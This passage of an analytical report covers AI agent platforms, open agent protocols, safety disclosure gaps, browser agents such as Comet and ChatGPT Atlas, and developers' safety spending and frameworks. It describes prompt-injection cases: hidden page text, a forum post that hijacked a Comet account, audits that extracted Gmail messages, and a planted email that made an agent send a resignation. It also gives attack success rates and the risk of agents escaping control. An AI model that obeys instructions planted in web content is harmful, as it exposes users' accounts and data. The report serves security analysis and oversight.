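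Platforms also increase the use of the products they are built on. Anthropic charges its normal token prices plus $0.08 for each hour an agent is running. A hypothetical 200-step job on Claude Sonnet 5 would use about $22 of tokens, and if it took two hours, the running charge would add 16 cents. Nearly all the revenue from running agents this way comes from tokens, and the cheap hosting encourages customers to use more of them. *The Plumbing Wars*, by trilogyai, contrasts this with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which sells packs of 25,000 credits for $200 a month, giving businesses a more predictable bill.

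Google said its products and APIs processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024 and over 480 trillion a year later. By April 2026, customers who connected directly to its models were using more than 16 billion tokens a minute, 60% more than in the previous quarter. Agents don't account for all of this growth, but they are well suited to continuing it because they can keep using tokens when nobody is typing.

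Such figures also help justify spending to investors. At the 2026 conference where Google presented its agent platform, Pichai announced that Alphabet planned more than $175 billion in capital spending that year. Kurian said paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise had risen 40% in a quarter. Without a starting number, the increase could be from 10,000 to 14,000 or from 10 million to 14 million. There is no direct evidence that Google timed the platform for investors, but an executive who asks investors to pay for data centres needs to show who will use the data centres.

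Some of these motives are stronger reasons to launch early than others. An unfinished product can attract developers and investors, but it earns little from tokens if agents on it keep failing. Launching late also does less harm to a company that already has many customers. trilogyai attributes Microsoft's lead in business agents mainly to its licensing relationships and pricing rather than to a particular launch.

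### Shared protocols make it easier to leave

In one week of May 2025, all four companies announced support for MCP, which Anthropic had introduced in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI has upgraded the Responses API with remote MCP servers* describes it as an open standard that manages access to outside tools and data.

A company that wants agents to use its software, such as a calendar, sets up an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of tools, such as one that finds a free hour and one that books a meeting, with a description of each. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, the platform sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Any platform that supports MCP can use the same server.

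Without a shared standard, connecting five platforms to 1,400 business systems would take 7,000 separate connectors. With a shared standard, each business system needs one server and each platform needs one client, or 1,405 programs in total. This helps smaller platforms most, since they can't pay for thousands of connectors. It also makes it easier for customers to switch platforms. If shared connectors cut the time needed to move an agent from 30 hours to 10, the business with 40 agents would recover the cost of switching in about 13 months instead of 40.

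The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies assign each other tasks. An agent publishes a short description of what it can do, and another agent sends it a task and receives progress reports and a result. For example, a travel-booking agent built on Google's platform could ask an expenses agent built on Microsoft's to check a hotel price against company rules. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026) reports that 150 organisations were using version 1.0 in their normal operations by April 2026.

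Google and Anthropic both gave up sole control of the protocols they invented. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, in June 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund there that December. Microsoft had already joined MCP's steering committee and helped write the protocol's sign-in rules. Companies can evidently compete hard on launch dates while cooperating on standards when each expects to gain from a larger market.

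Much of the lock-in remains under these protocols because they carry requests between an agent and a tool but don't move the agent's memory, its permissions or the tests a business has written for it. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of 30 leading agents supported MCP and six supported A2A, but that companies often promoted their own connectors over open ones. Microsoft's Toolboxes feature gives an agent one MCP connection to many tools, while Foundry stores the passwords. Other companies' agents can use the connection, but the business still depends on Microsoft to provide it.

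Easier connections also bring security problems. OpenAI warns developers to connect only to MCP servers they trust, because a malicious one can steal sensitive data from anything the model is reading. The sample code just above the warning lets the model call a server without approval, although that server only searches OpenAI's public documentation. On a platform with thousands of connectors, people who may not know the risks have to make many more decisions about which servers to trust and when to require approval.

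### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues compiled the 2025 AI Agent Index to find out what companies disclose about agents. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were public, general-purpose and either widely searched for or made by an important company. Twelve were chat applications, five operated a browser or computer, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, and 13 were platforms for automating business work, including Copilot Studio and Gemini Enterprise.

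Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from documents that were public by 31 December 2025. Each researcher covered certain fields for every agent, which made the answers more consistent, and a second person checked them. The researchers ran no tests of their own. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

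Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields (56%), compared with about 8% of entries in the other fields. The business platforms had the largest share of missing information.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser and computer agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
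| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Nine developers published scores on capability benchmarks. Companies therefore gave customers capability results more often than safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes broad principles but only selected evidence.

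The companies differed widely. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one. All four agents with their own cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which compete most directly to build the best models. If competition by itself caused secrecy about safety, these three should have done worst. Their size, their published safety frameworks and the attention of outside researchers probably all helped.

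The business platforms published much more about data protection than about agent behaviour. Many had certificates from auditors who had checked, for instance, how they store customer records. These certificates are useful, but they don't show whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. The software company HubSpot reported that a security firm had tried to break into its agent platform, but gave neither the method nor the results.

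### A tested model can still make an unsafe agent

Many platforms rely on the model developer's tests. But an agent is a model plus instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and each of these can change what happens. In a simple chat window, a prompt injection at worst makes the model give a strange answer. If the same model has access to the customer database and company email, the injection can make it send the customer list to a stranger.

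Errors also accumulate. A model that gets 99.5% of individual steps right will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time, if the errors are independent. A good harness might catch most of the errors, while a bad one might repeat a payment because it lost track of the first. A test of the model alone can't distinguish a good harness from a bad one.

The maker of a platform can't test every agent in advance either. A customer who connects an agent to three of 1,400 business systems can choose from about 456 million combinations. The platform company knows its own software but not every customer's rules. Customers know which systems their agents use, but they can't examine the model. HubSpot's platform, for example, asks for human approval by default, but a customer can set up an agent to start automatically when a record changes and act without approval.

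Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 13 business platforms described optional safeguards that customers could set up, but no way of isolating an agent from other systems. The 2026 launches improved on this. Microsoft added isolation and a tool that attacks a customer's agent to find its weaknesses. Google's platform can run an agent through thousands of simulated conversations before anyone uses it. OpenAI lets a customer require approval before an agent sends an email or edits a spreadsheet.

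These tools let a business test its agents properly even if it couldn't have written such tools itself. They also let the platform company sell agents to customers who never open the testing page. A platform company could address this by automatically running a basic set of tests and refusing to publish any agent that fails.

A company that disclosed no tests may still have run some. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. A business supplier may show its test results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A small company may have tested an agent thoroughly but had no one to write up the results. The researchers also read only English and Chinese documents.

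Even so, companies usually publish results that make them look good. A developer that ran careful tests and got good results would gain from saying so if customers cared. That so many developers published nothing suggests that some had no results, some had poor ones, and many had customers who didn't ask. Public documents can't show how many companies belong in each group. Buyers can find out more easily than researchers can, by refusing to buy until they see the tests.

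### Agent washing and real use

Some products sold as agents may not be agents. The research company Gartner popularised the term "agent washing" for the relabelling of older software, such as chatbots and programs that repeat a fixed series of clicks. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. It also predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of high costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks.

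Both figures are rough. Gartner's announcement did not list the 130 companies, so outsiders can't check the count, and the deadline for the prediction is still a year away. Gartner also earns money by advising businesses on which technology to buy, and businesses have a reason to pay for that advice if the market is full of false agents. The estimate may still be right, but buyers shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

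Google's renaming of Vertex AI is hard to classify. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) called it "a significant rebranding", while WWT's *Google Cloud Next 2026 Highlights* (2026) described it as more than that. WWT, a technology services company, can earn money by installing such systems. But developers had been building agents on Vertex AI since 2024, and the new version added real functions, so the renaming doesn't fit Gartner's definition well. The new name could still mislead people about demand, because customers who use the platform only to adjust an ordinary model now appear to be customers of an agent platform.

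Microsoft's figure has a similar weakness. The company said in May 2025 that more than 230,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio to build "AI agents and automations". In 2023 the product absorbed an older Microsoft tool for making scripted chatbots, and an automation can be as simple as forwarding a form. The figure also includes every organisation that has ever used the product, even those that made one test agent and abandoned it.

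Surveys suggest that many organisations were interested in agents but that heavy use was less common. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey reported that 39% were experimenting and 23% were expanding their use in at least one part of the business. In a January 2025 Gartner poll of 3,412 people who attended one of its webinars, 19% said their organisations had invested heavily in agents and 42% cautiously. People who attend a webinar on new technology are probably keener than average, and both firms sell advice on the subject.

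Customers' accounts are more specific but come mostly from the sellers. Kurian reported that Virgin Voyages had more than 1,000 agents and that GE Appliances had over 800 in manufacturing and logistics. These counts don't measure how much work the agents do. Virgin Voyages' claim that its agents had cut the time needed to create advertising campaigns by 40% is more informative, though Google chose the example and gave no details of the comparison.

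The platforms already record much better evidence of whether agents work than token counts, which also rise when an agent keeps repeating a failed step. OpenAI's platform shows a customer how many times each agent has run and how many people use it, and Google's can score agents continuously on real work. If the companies published the share of agents still in use after three months and how often people had to correct them, buyers could tell whether a product works or has only been given a new name.

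## Browser agents sold with a known weakness: Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

A browser agent can open any page on the web and use any account its user is logged in to, whereas an agent on a business platform works with the systems its owner has connected to it. In 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and OpenAI each released a browser with a built-in agent. Both companies knew before launch that attackers could take control of the agent by planting text in a web page, and neither had a complete fix. The complaint here is more that the companies launched despite what the tests found than that they skipped tests.

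### Why companies want the browser

Google's Chrome had about 72% of the world market in September 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Browser, Directly Challenging Google Chrome’s Dominance*. That position helps Google earn money from advertising and shopping. Forrester's *Don’t Call It A Browser War* pointed out that a browser would also let OpenAI track what people do outside ChatGPT. If the browser handled people's logins, an agent could buy things for them. Oreskovic (2025) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* that OpenAI wanted people to start at ChatGPT when they go online.

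| Date | Launch |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Perplexity releases Comet, mainly to subscribers paying $200 a month, and later makes it free |
| August 2025 | Anthropic starts a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser |
| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Atlas for Apple computers, with a preview of its agent for paying users |

Google and Microsoft added their assistants, Gemini and Copilot, to Chrome and Edge, browsers people already had. A newcomer had to give people a reason to switch, and an agent that could act inside their accounts was the obvious candidate.

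### How a web page can give an agent orders

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a recipe for tomato soup. The recipe's author has added a line in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to describe the soup as a pirate would. The user can't see the line, but the model receives it. If the model treats the line as an instruction, the user gets a summary in pirate talk.

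This is a harmless prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the security expert Schneier (2025) considers the weakness behind it a fundamental property of current language models.

The same trick is much more serious when the user is logged in to other sites. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, so a recipe page can't read the visitor's email in the next tab. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that this protection is useless against a hijacked agent, because the agent can open the email as the user. A comment on a public forum could therefore expose someone's messages or bank account.

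### What researchers found in Comet

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar agent. Brave therefore had a commercial interest in Comet's faults, but it gave Perplexity almost four weeks to fix the first one before publishing it.

When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, a request to summarise one forum post let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked. Brave published its findings on 20 August and then discovered that the later fix was also incomplete.

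Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," in a statement quoted by PPC Land. The company also pointed to its bug bounty programme. In October, Chaikin and Sahib described another way to inject instructions into Comet, and a similar weakness in the Fellou browser, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They concluded that the problem affected the whole product category.

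Perplexity had seen this kind of attack before it launched Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) recounts that Perplexity hired the security firm to audit the browser. In April 2025, three months before the release, the firm's testers built several attacks that copied a user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary of a page. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Brave's findings suggest that Perplexity fixed them without solving the general problem.

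Perplexity was much less cautious with customers. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reported that the company told businesses the security features they needed were "already built into the core of Comet". An audit had found several ways to steal email, and even after repairs, its findings didn't justify such a broad promise.

### Comet and ChatGPT Agent in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues rated Comet at levels 4 to 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where level 5 means the user only watches. This was the highest rating in their index. They reported that users could not easily intervene once Comet had started a task. They found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no benchmark results, although Perplexity had published research on defences against prompt injection.

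The Trail of Bits audit shows that outside testing had taken place. But the firm published its account in February 2026, seven weeks after the index's cut-off date and seven months after Comet's launch, so early customers had no way to learn what the auditors found. Perplexity had also announced in November 2025 that Comet would ask permission before logging in or completing a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. That announcement doesn't match the index's description of an agent that proceeds without approval.

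Staufer and colleagues contrasted Comet with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had released in July 2025. ChatGPT Agent worked in a virtual browser on a computer that OpenAI hosted, asked the user before sensitive steps such as paying, and had its own system card. Atlas then put this agent into the user's own browser.

| | Comet | ChatGPT Agent | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | The user's browser | A virtual browser | The user's browser |
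| When it asks the user | Before logins and purchases, from November 2025 | Before sensitive steps such as paying | Before steps such as buying or sending email |
| Safety tests published by the end of 2025 | None found for the agent | System card | No card of its own |

For Atlas, OpenAI referred readers to the ChatGPT Agent system card, which described thousands of hours of attempts to break the agent's defences. That work was relevant, but it tested an agent in a different setting. OpenAI knew the new setting brought new risks, because it added safeguards for logged-in sites and browsing history. A separate card for Atlas could have reported how well those safeguards worked.

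### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) acknowledged that the safeguards "will not stop every attack". The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out, without access to their accounts.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and predicted that attackers would put significant time and resources into exploiting it. He listed the company's defences, including systems to detect and block attacks and training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions. He recommended the logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

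Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted most of the statement and praised the logged-out mode, but thought it unfair to make ordinary users decide when a login was safe. The feature that paused the agent did not seem to work when Willison tried it on a bank's website and on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Willison also argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. If 100,000 people ask their agents to summarise a page with a hidden instruction that works 1% of the time, the attack succeeds 1,000 times. An attacker can also keep changing the instruction until it works more often.

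### The case for release

OpenAI defends releasing Atlas mainly with the argument Microsoft used for Bing, that real use exposes faults the company can then fix. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and concludes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, a company that waited for a complete solution would never release a browser agent. People still use email although scams persist, because filters and experience keep the losses tolerable.

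There is good evidence that real use provides useful information. For *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models voted on each suspicious page, leaving 58,036 that appeared to contain a working instruction to an agent. The researchers added several types of attack to their catalogue because they often saw them on real sites.

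They then built a test set, mostly from these injections, with two versions of each page that differed only in the injection, and trained a small detector on part of it. When given the pages' HTML code, the detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, compared with 14.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and was more accurate overall. An agent that opens 50 harmless pages a day would raise less than one false alarm a day instead of about seven, so users are more likely to leave the filter switched on.

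Companies can find new attacks without exposing customers. OpenAI trained a model to invent prompt injections, try them on a simulated copy of the Atlas agent and learn from the results. The model found attack strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the test inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

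OpenAI described this work in December 2025, two months after launching Atlas, and gave users a version of the agent trained to resist the new attacks. The update supports OpenAI's claim that it fixes problems quickly, but weakens the claim that customers had to use the product first, because OpenAI found these attacks internally. More time with the automated attacker before the launch might have uncovered some of them sooner.

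OpenAI advised users not to give the agent broad requests, such as telling it to review their emails and do whatever was needed. But people want an assistant largely to avoid spelling out every step, so a user who follows all the advice gets a safer product, but one that is less useful than OpenAI advertised.

### The case for waiting

In December 2025, Gartner advised businesses not to use the new browsers. Its analysts wrote that "CISOs [chief information security officers] must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future," according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns, which include prompt injection, stolen passwords, agents that buy the wrong thing, and employees who let an agent complete their security training.

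Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because employees were already using the tools. This is a fair warning about enforcement, but widespread use doesn't make the products safer. A business can at least keep an agent away from its most sensitive systems, while someone at home has no security department to make that decision for them.

Companies could also delay a release just until basic safeguards are ready, without waiting for a perfect defence. Chaikin and Sahib wanted browsers to keep agents separate from ordinary browsing and to ask the user before any sensitive action. Someone who wants a forum post summarised doesn't need an agent that can send email. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Perplexity could have included its November permission steps in July, since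 asking before a purchase requires no new research.

Anthropic entered the same market more cautiously. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported in August 2025 that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks in Anthropic's own tests from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic decided that this was still too high for general release, which came a year later. The pilot version could not visit financial sites, and users had to confirm purchases.

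Competition therefore did not force every company to sell a browser agent widely in 2025. Anthropic still exposed some users to the risk during its pilot, and it probably lost less by waiting than Perplexity or OpenAI would have, because it earned most of its money from businesses that paid for its models directly. Perplexity and OpenAI were trying to win consumers from Google, which gave them a clear commercial motive to launch early. But OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention Comet, and neither company has said that a rival determined its launch date.

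### Attack rates and products in late 2026

Developers' own figures improved greatly within a year. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 on a test first developed for the pilot. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous Opus model.

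Such results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Chen and colleagues found an even larger difference. They tried injections from their collection on seven models, first unchanged and then revised after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all.

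| Model | Success with the original injection | Success within 64 attempts | Success within 64 attempts, when the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The last column covers attacks meant to alter files, messages or other data, which usually matter more than attacks that only distort an answer. Chen and colleagues tested models in a closed environment, so finished products with more safeguards may do better. Still, the results explain how Sonnet 5 could score zero on Anthropic's older test and remain vulnerable. A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers improve their models against it, and a real attacker can buy the product and practise on it.

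Being able to recognise an attack didn't reliably protect a model from it. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified the page as an attack in a separate test. A product could use this ability by having a second model check each page before the agent acts on it.

Some attacks manipulate a browser agent without giving it an instruction that could be detected. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of live products in November 2026 in which Comet ignored ordinary injected instructions in every trial, but fake reviews swayed its recommendation in 60% of trials.

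Comet remained on sale in 2026, but OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) explained that OpenAI was merging its products into one desktop app and cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. Security was not the stated reason, but the article noted that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details.

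OpenAI moved the browser agent into the new app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* promised support for account logins and downloads. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it listed the agent's inability to download files as a safeguard.

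## What developers spend on safety, and rules that depend on rivals

A developer can keep all its tests and still give less to safety by hiring fewer safety researchers, giving them fewer chips, or rewriting the rules on when it has to stop. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that companies will shift resources from safety to speed as strong rivals enter the race. This is hard to check because developers publish almost no figures on safety spending. They do publish their safety frameworks, several of which now depend partly on what rivals do.

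### Why safety spending is hard to measure

Safety spending can be measured in staff, money or computing power, and the results can differ widely for the same company. A researcher who studies the inner workings of a small model needs a salary and a few chips, while a team that trains large models to resist attacks may need thousands of chips. So a company could have 15% of its researchers working on safety and give them only 5% of its computing power.

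Some work improves both safety and the product. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models do what people intend, and the same method made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. A filter against prompt injection protects a browser agent's users and makes the browser easier to sell.

Suppose a developer divides every 100 hours of computing for research as follows:

- 4 hours on studying how models might come to deceive people
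- 3 hours on testing for dangerous abilities
- 8 hours on training models to refuse harmful requests and resist attacks
- 85 hours on everything else

It could honestly report a safety share of 4%, 7% or 15%, depending on what it counts.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose how rules limiting research on more capable AI should define that research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as safety, since companies could relabel their work to get around a limit. A company that wants to look responsible has a similar reason to define safety broadly.

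Safety work can grow even as its share of a developer's computing power falls. If a developer triples its computing power and cuts the safety share from 10% to 6%, its safety researchers have 80% more computing power than before. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous the new models are.

### The available figures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* made the use of computing power one of three things the company would measure and report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the most direct figure, Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

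| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: about 6% | Safety work's share of computing power for AI research and development | Salaries, and computing power that serves customers |
| OpenAI's non-profit foundation, October 2025: $25 billion | Planned spending on health and "AI resilience" together | The split between the two, and OpenAI's own research |
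| OpenAI, February 2026: $7.5 million | A grant for outside research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend | OpenAI's own research |

These figures can't be added together or used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's covers a single week, and a large training run that started or ended that week could have changed it considerably. It is also the company's own estimate, based on its own definition.

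Anthropic's 6% can at least be compared with the assumptions in race models. Gan's model assumes that labs use 50% of all their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, so safety gets about 9% of the research total. If Anthropic also used half its computing power for capability research, its 6% of the research total would be about 3.2% of all its computing power, well below Gan's 5%. Labs could give safety more by taking computing power from serving customers instead of from research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that this would reduce the risk without delaying new models.

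Financial documents are less useful. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. The $630 billion of infrastructure deals in Anthropic's prospectus can't be divided by purpose either, because the same chips can run safety experiments and serve customers. The research group Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, but it has no category for safety and could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

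Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor such figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that every frontier developer regularly report how much computing power it uses for AI research, for safety research and for customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. A year of such reports from several companies would show whether safety research's share of computing power falls when a strong rival appears, which figures from one week at one company can't show.

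### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger public promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. The team was to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, would lead it.

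OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded, because the words "to date" limited it to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by then. If the team could use 20 of them throughout, and OpenAI's total tripled every year, the team's share would fall to 0.7% after three years. The announcement also mentioned the next four years, so a stricter reader could spread the 20% over the whole period, which would leave the team with only five chips at a time.

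Even so, OpenAI reportedly did not provide the promised computing power. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. TechCrunch had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI often denied the team even a fraction of the promised amount.

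By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the two days after GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week. Leike wrote on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month.

Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post, Altman and Greg Brockman defended the company's record of releasing models safely and said they were willing to delay any model that had not yet met their safety standard. Neither post included a figure for the team's computing power, which would have been the simplest answer to the complaint.

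OpenAI moved the team's remaining researchers into other research groups and put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of alignment work. It did not set up another team with a reserved share of computing power. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. In late May, the board had created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. In September it became an independent board committee without him and gained the power to delay a launch, which the old team had lacked. The committee did no research of its own.

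Spreading safety researchers across a company can be a good idea because they work with the people who build the models, but it also makes a cut in their resources harder to notice. When a single team has been promised a share of resources, its leaders can complain publicly if they don't get it, as Leike did.

This is some of the best evidence that a developer gave up safety work, because the shortfall can be compared with a specific promise and one of the team's leaders confirmed part of the story under his own name. The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker. Leike blamed products rather than any particular rival, and chips were scarce throughout the company after ChatGPT became popular, because OpenAI needed them to serve customers and to train the models that would keep those customers.

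### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A company that strictly followed its own safety framework could lose customers to a less careful rival. The main developers have dealt with this risk in different ways.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cases where any other frontier developer put the world at serious risk by passing a danger threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards.

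OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

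| Framework | What other developers do | What the company may then do | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own | No set minimum |
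| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | To announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stay close enough that Anthropic has no clear lead | Continue development despite a significant risk | Regular public reports on risk, some with outside review |

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. It treated some protections as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. For example, securing a model's weights protects the public less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another developer. Google DeepMind has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned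 models and models used inside the company.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry, and dropped its promise to pause alone. According to *Time*, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's position that it would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

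OpenAI's 2025 provision is stricter than Anthropic's new policy in that it sets a minimum and requires a public announcement. Anthropic's policy is more open about what the company would probably do in a close race. A promise to stop is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and outsiders who believed the promise might see less need for regulation.

### When a clause about rivals makes sense

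Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of criminals' requests for help breaking into computers, but also refuse some legitimate requests from security staff. A rival then releases a model that is just as useful for break-ins and has no safeguards, so the criminals can use that instead. If OpenAI leaves its filters unchanged, it loses honest customers and prevents almost no crime, so relaxing them a little may be reasonable.

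This depends on the two models being equally useful to criminals. If OpenAI's model is better, its filters still deny them something they can't get elsewhere. A developer that wants to relax its rules has a reason to overestimate the rival's model, and may have had little time to test it.

The argument is also weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. A criminal needs only one model without safeguards, so a second adds little danger. But if two companies each run an agent with a 1% chance of escaping control, the second nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, to almost 2%. Yet OpenAI's provision applies to every kind of danger in its framework, including AI that can improve itself.

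Such clauses can also spread lower safety standards from one company to the next. Suppose companies A and B each let 1% of attacks through, and a new competitor, C, lets 10% through. A relaxes its safeguards to 9%, which is still safer than C. B then cites both companies and relaxes its own to 8%. A and B can each truthfully say they are safer than the rivals they responded to, but they now let through eight or nine times as many attacks as before.

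OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should limit this, but it works less well if each company judges only its own changes. If five companies each raise the total risk by 4%, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise it by about 22%.

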